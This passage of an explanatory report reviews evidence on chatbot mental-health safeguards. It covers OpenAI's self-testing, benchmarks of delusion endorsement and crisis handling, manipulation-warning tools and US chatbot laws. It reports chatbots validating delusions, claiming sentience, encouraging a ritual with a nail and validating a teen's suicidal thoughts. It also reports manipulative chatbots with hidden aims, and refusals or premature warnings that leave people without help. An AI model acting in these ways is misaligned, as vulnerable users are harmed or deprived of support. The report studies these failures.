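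OpenAI also chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, which can exaggerate an improvement. If two equally good models each fail on a random 20% of 1,000 prompts, a test built from the 200 prompts the older model failed will score that model at 0% and the newer one at about 80%. OpenAI doesn't say which model's failures guided its choice, so outsiders can't tell how much the selection affected the results. It does warn that the error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use.

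A company that grades itself this way can tell whether a change moved its model in the intended direction. The size of the improvement is less certain, and the results don't show how ChatGPT compares with its competitors.

### What independent tests found

Shen, Hamati and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, tested three versions of ChatGPT about five weeks before the update. They wrote 79 statements that someone with psychotic symptoms might make and 79 ordinary ones, and sent them all to each version. Clinicians rated the replies blind. A psychotic statement raised the odds of a worse rating 43-fold in the free version, 14-fold in GPT-4o and 9-fold in GPT-5. The margins of error for GPT-4o and GPT-5 overlap widely, so the study doesn't show that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o.

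The free version's weak result matters because the psychiatrists think poorer users are at greater risk of psychosis, as The Washington Times (2026) reports. A safeguard that only paying customers receive would miss many of the people who need it. The results were already dated when they appeared in March 2026, because OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by then, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026).

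DelusionEval, the test that replays real conversations, covers later models. The table shows how often some of them produced each of four behaviours in conversations that Moore and colleagues selected for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Misrepresented itself as sentient | Discouraged self-harm | Discouraged violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 18.1% | 16.6% | 7.2% |
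| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% | 3.6% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o endorsed delusions about twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo, but the later GPT-5.4 almost never did. Across companies, newer and larger models were not reliably safer, so greater general ability doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. A chatbot that avoids harmful statements can still fail to help someone in danger. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with published weights, seldom endorsed delusions but also hardly ever discouraged self-harm.

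All these models have successors, and rankings can change quickly. Grok 4.20 did badly here, but a later Grok ranked first among 26 models in Huang and colleagues' test of a code of conduct.

### Do the improvements last in long conversations?

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) found in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that a long conversation made some models more dangerous and others safer. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. By the end of the 116-turn conversation, the chatbot had taken the name Anima and was claiming to be conscious. The team gave five models none, part or all of this conversation, followed by test messages such as a plan to stop taking psychiatric medication. Raters scored each reply for risk from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it.

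GPT-4o's average risk rose from 0.77 with no earlier conversation to 1.50 with part of it and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was risky even with no earlier conversation. When a user opened by writing that his reflection was a malevolent being, it told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting a psalm backwards. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.26 and 0.12, and they did more to protect Lee as the history grew. They often admitted that earlier replies had been wrong, so that the change of tone wouldn't feel like a betrayal.

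Moore and colleagues found the opposite in a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, which became less likely to discourage self-harm when they added 350 earlier messages. The results may differ because Lee's history makes his illness steadily more obvious, whereas the older parts of a real log may be ordinary chat that distracts from the warning signs. Nicholls and colleagues used a single invented history and mostly collected one reply per test, so their results show that a model can stay safe over a long conversation, but not that GPT-5.2 would do so with most users.

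In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated slide into psychosis. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 recognised a possible clinical problem by day 6 and advised the user to step away from the chatbot by day 7. GPT-5.1 Instant settled on a clinical explanation by day 21, but it kept offering its own support and never advised the user to step away. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, never treated the messages as signs of illness.

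### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*DistressBench* (2026) found a similar gap between recognition and action in 25 leading models' conversations about suicide and self-harm. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every clinician-written criterion for recognising the crisis, it missed at least one step that clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. In most of those cases, the model still offered some route to help.

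Another test, *K-Bench* (2026), gives a more favourable picture of the best models. It covers 33 models and 200 simulated conversations, some involving suicide, domestic violence or drug misuse. The top models scored above 95 for handling risk, but weaker models varied widely in how well they explored it. A model can score highly on one test and miss a step on another because each result depends on what that test's clinicians required.

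A crisis number doesn't make the rest of a reply safe. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that Grok 4.3 offered crisis lines to a simulated teenage girl while validating her suicidal thoughts. A checker that only looked for a phone number would have passed this reply.

Two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show which limit made the difference. Changing one thing about the same model is more informative. In *K-Bench*, instructions to behave like a therapist improved some models, mainly the weaker ones, but extra reasoning brought no average improvement. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested telling the model how delusional the user's latest language scored. This substantially slowed the growth of delusional language in simulated conversations. Both results support the idea that missing limits cause some of the bad behaviour, though neither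 study involved real patients.

### Warnings and detectors

Some tools try to protect users without changing the chatbot. AI Watchdog, for example, monitors a conversation in the browser and warns of manipulative replies. When a brief warning appeared at the moment of manipulation, people accepted 53.7% of the recommendations the chatbot steered them towards, compared with 71.7% without the tool. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also tested a version that made people write a response to the warning. People using it accepted 63.0%, which wasn't clearly different from the rate without the tool. Explaining manipulation tactics beforehand didn't clearly help either.

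People who received the brief warnings were no better at pointing out manipulative replies. The warnings may simply have made them more suspicious of everything the chatbot recommended.

DISARM warns users about manipulation by naming the tactic in a chatbot's reply and the hidden aim it may serve. Smith and colleagues had 488 people ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Those who saw DISARM's explanations moved 78% less towards that aim. This is a large effect, but every chatbot in the experiment was manipulative. A tool that also attached these warnings to honest advice might do equally well on this measure, while leading people to reject advice they needed.

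Detectors for children face a similar problem. GAUGE looks for conversations that become emotionally harmful without any explicit language by tracking how likely the model is to use certain emotional words as it writes each reply. Park and colleagues report that GAUGE would rank a randomly chosen harmful conversation above a harmless one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for Llama Guard, a widely used filter, and 50% for guessing.

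GAUGE let through 6% of 299 requests unsuitable for children, compared with 97% for Llama Guard. But the right response to all 299 was to refuse, so a filter that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. Park and colleagues acknowledge that GAUGE may flag a supportive sentence such as "I understand why you feel hopeless", because it can't easily distinguish sympathy from encouragement.

### From better replies to fewer injuries

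None of these studies shows that fewer people became ill, hurt themselves or died after a company added a limit. Research on outcomes is generally scarce. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and the seventh used simulated users.

Hospital records could in principle fill the gap, but the Vanderbilt records contain few cases. Bergson and colleagues found only 28 in more than three years of records, which run to mid-April 2026, just over six months after OpenAI's update. If a hospital normally saw one case a month and a safeguard halved the risk, it would average three cases in six months instead of six. Even without a safeguard, it would see three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance. Doctors who had recently learned to ask about chatbots might also record more cases even if the true number were falling.

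The evidence is better that a chatbot's messages affect what people feel and do. In randomised experiments, people left sooner after a neutral farewell than after a manipulative one, and felt less sad at parting from a chatbot that didn't try to build a relationship. The warning tools changed people's choices and beliefs. Limits that change a chatbot's replies can therefore affect people, at least in the short term, but the experiments didn't measure lasting injuries.

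Abuse is the exception, because the message or image can itself be the harm. After X restricted Grok's image tools in January 2026, Grok posted far fewer images, and each sexualised picture of a real woman that it didn't post spared her humiliation. Complaints of sexual harassment by Replika also fell after its maker restricted sexual features, although press coverage may have influenced what people wrote.

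Some limits are justified even without proof of the other harms. Showing a crisis hotline number to a user who doesn't need it does little harm, so weak evidence is enough to justify it. A company should have stronger evidence that users will benefit before it takes away an AI companion that someone has talked to every night for two years.

### What people lose

Replika users grieved publicly when the company removed erotic role-play in February 2023, and the following month it restored the feature for people who had joined before the change. The restriction had protected some users from unwanted advances, but it also took away a feature others had chosen and in some cases paid for.

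OpenAI faced a similar problem with GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. It retired GPT-4o in 2026. Nicholls and colleagues note that later versions of GPT-4o encouraged stronger emotional attachment, and in some cases romance. The people most exposed to its faults were therefore probably among those who lost most when OpenAI removed it. The protests show that some users were upset, but not how many, or whether they were better off a few months later.

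Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, after capping their daily use. This stopped the sexual role-play that campaigners had found on children's accounts, provided the company identified the children correctly. It also stopped harmless storytelling, and some lonely teenagers will have lost a character they were fond of. Judging the ban would require knowing how these teenagers were doing months later and what they used instead. Character.AI's records can't show that, because they end when a user leaves.

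Cautious replies can also deprive people of help. Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended professional help and a break from the chatbot on day 3 of Sterna and colleagues' script, when the user had reported only mild oddities. The researchers call this premature. The user in the script did become psychotic, so the early warning looks justified in hindsight, but many people who sleep badly and notice strange coincidences never become psychotic. The study had no second script about someone who stayed well, so it can't show how often such warnings would be false alarms.

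A refusal that offers nothing is a worse outcome. In Moore and colleagues' test, 5.4% of all replies were refusals, but the rate was 13.6% in the part that tested whether replies acknowledged the feelings behind self-harm. Someone who has finally admitted to such feelings may take a refusal to mean that nobody wants to hear about them. The tests of ChatGPT's teen mode also showed that new limits don't always increase referrals.

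People may also move to an app with fewer limits. If a new limit halves the risk of some injury for an app's users, but a fifth of them leave for an app three times as risky as the original was before the limit, the total number of injuries stays the same (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1). None of the studies above measures how many people switch. Some people may be tempted to, since just over half of those who tried three styles of chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study preferred the sycophantic one. Products also differ greatly. Grok 4.20 endorsed delusions about 50 times as often as GPT-5.4, though this doesn't mean it would injure 50 times as many people.

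Customers' ability to switch providers is an argument for rules that cover every provider, because a careful company then loses fewer customers to a careless one. Such rules still can't restrict a model that someone runs on their own computer.

### What the new laws require

American states have begun to write such rules. In the first seven months of 2026, governors signed 16 chatbot bills, out of about 100 proposed in 34 states. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission that advises Virginia's legislature, describes the provisions that most of the proposals share. The table lists each provision with the harms it addresses and a likely weakness.

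| Requirement | Harm it addresses | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular notices that the chatbot isn't human | Delusions about the chatbot; attachment | People can be frightened by, or attached to, something they know is software |
| Detecting a crisis and referring the user to help | Suicide and self-harm | The rest of the reply may still be harmful |
| No posing as a licensed medical professional | Bad treatment advice | A chatbot can advise against a drug without claiming a licence |
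| Limits on sexual content for minors | Sexual exploitation | The company must know the user's age |
| Limits on manipulative design and unpredictable rewards for minors | Manipulation and dependence | Adults remain unprotected |
| Reports on safety and incidents | All of them, indirectly | A company can report only what it detects |

New York passed the first of these laws in 2025, requiring operators of AI companions to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts. California followed the same year with a law that many other states have copied. It requires a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and bans sexually explicit material for users known to be minors. Minors must also be reminded every three hours to take a break, so the 13-year-old patient in Britain who talked to a chatbot for five hours at night would have received one reminder.

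California's law lost the support of many campaign groups after legislators added exemptions the industry had asked for, including ones for smart speakers and video games. JCOTS reports concern that the long lists of exemptions in these laws could exclude mainstream chatbots. Terms such as "reasonable efforts" are also vague, and no technical agency exists to define them. Enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general, whose offices often lack staff. Companies might also challenge the laws on free-speech grounds, as Character.AI did when Sewell Setzer's mother sued it.

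Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The House had approved a bill that would require chatbots to disclose that they aren't human and to give minors crisis resources and break reminders. Another proposal would ban minors from AI companions, and a third would stop states from passing laws on the matters it covers.

The EU's AI Act restricts manipulation and requires providers to make clear that people are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Italy had already used its data protection law against Replika, which shows that a regulator can sometimes act without a law about chatbots.

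Virginia hasn't passed a chatbot law, and JCOTS recommends a different approach from California's. The law would cover all chatbots, because people also seek companionship from general assistants. It would require a reminder to every user to take a break every two hours and forbid designs that make it hard to leave. At least one companion app already works without such designs. Romantic and sexual features would be off by default, but adults could turn them on, so the limit would restrict them less than a ban.

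JCOTS also wants companies to report harmful incidents to state health agencies, and wants local mental health services to record crises linked to digital products. Counts of referrals would measure only how chatbots behave. Clinic records could begin to show whether fewer people are injured after a limit takes effect, if clinics ask about chatbots the same way before and after.
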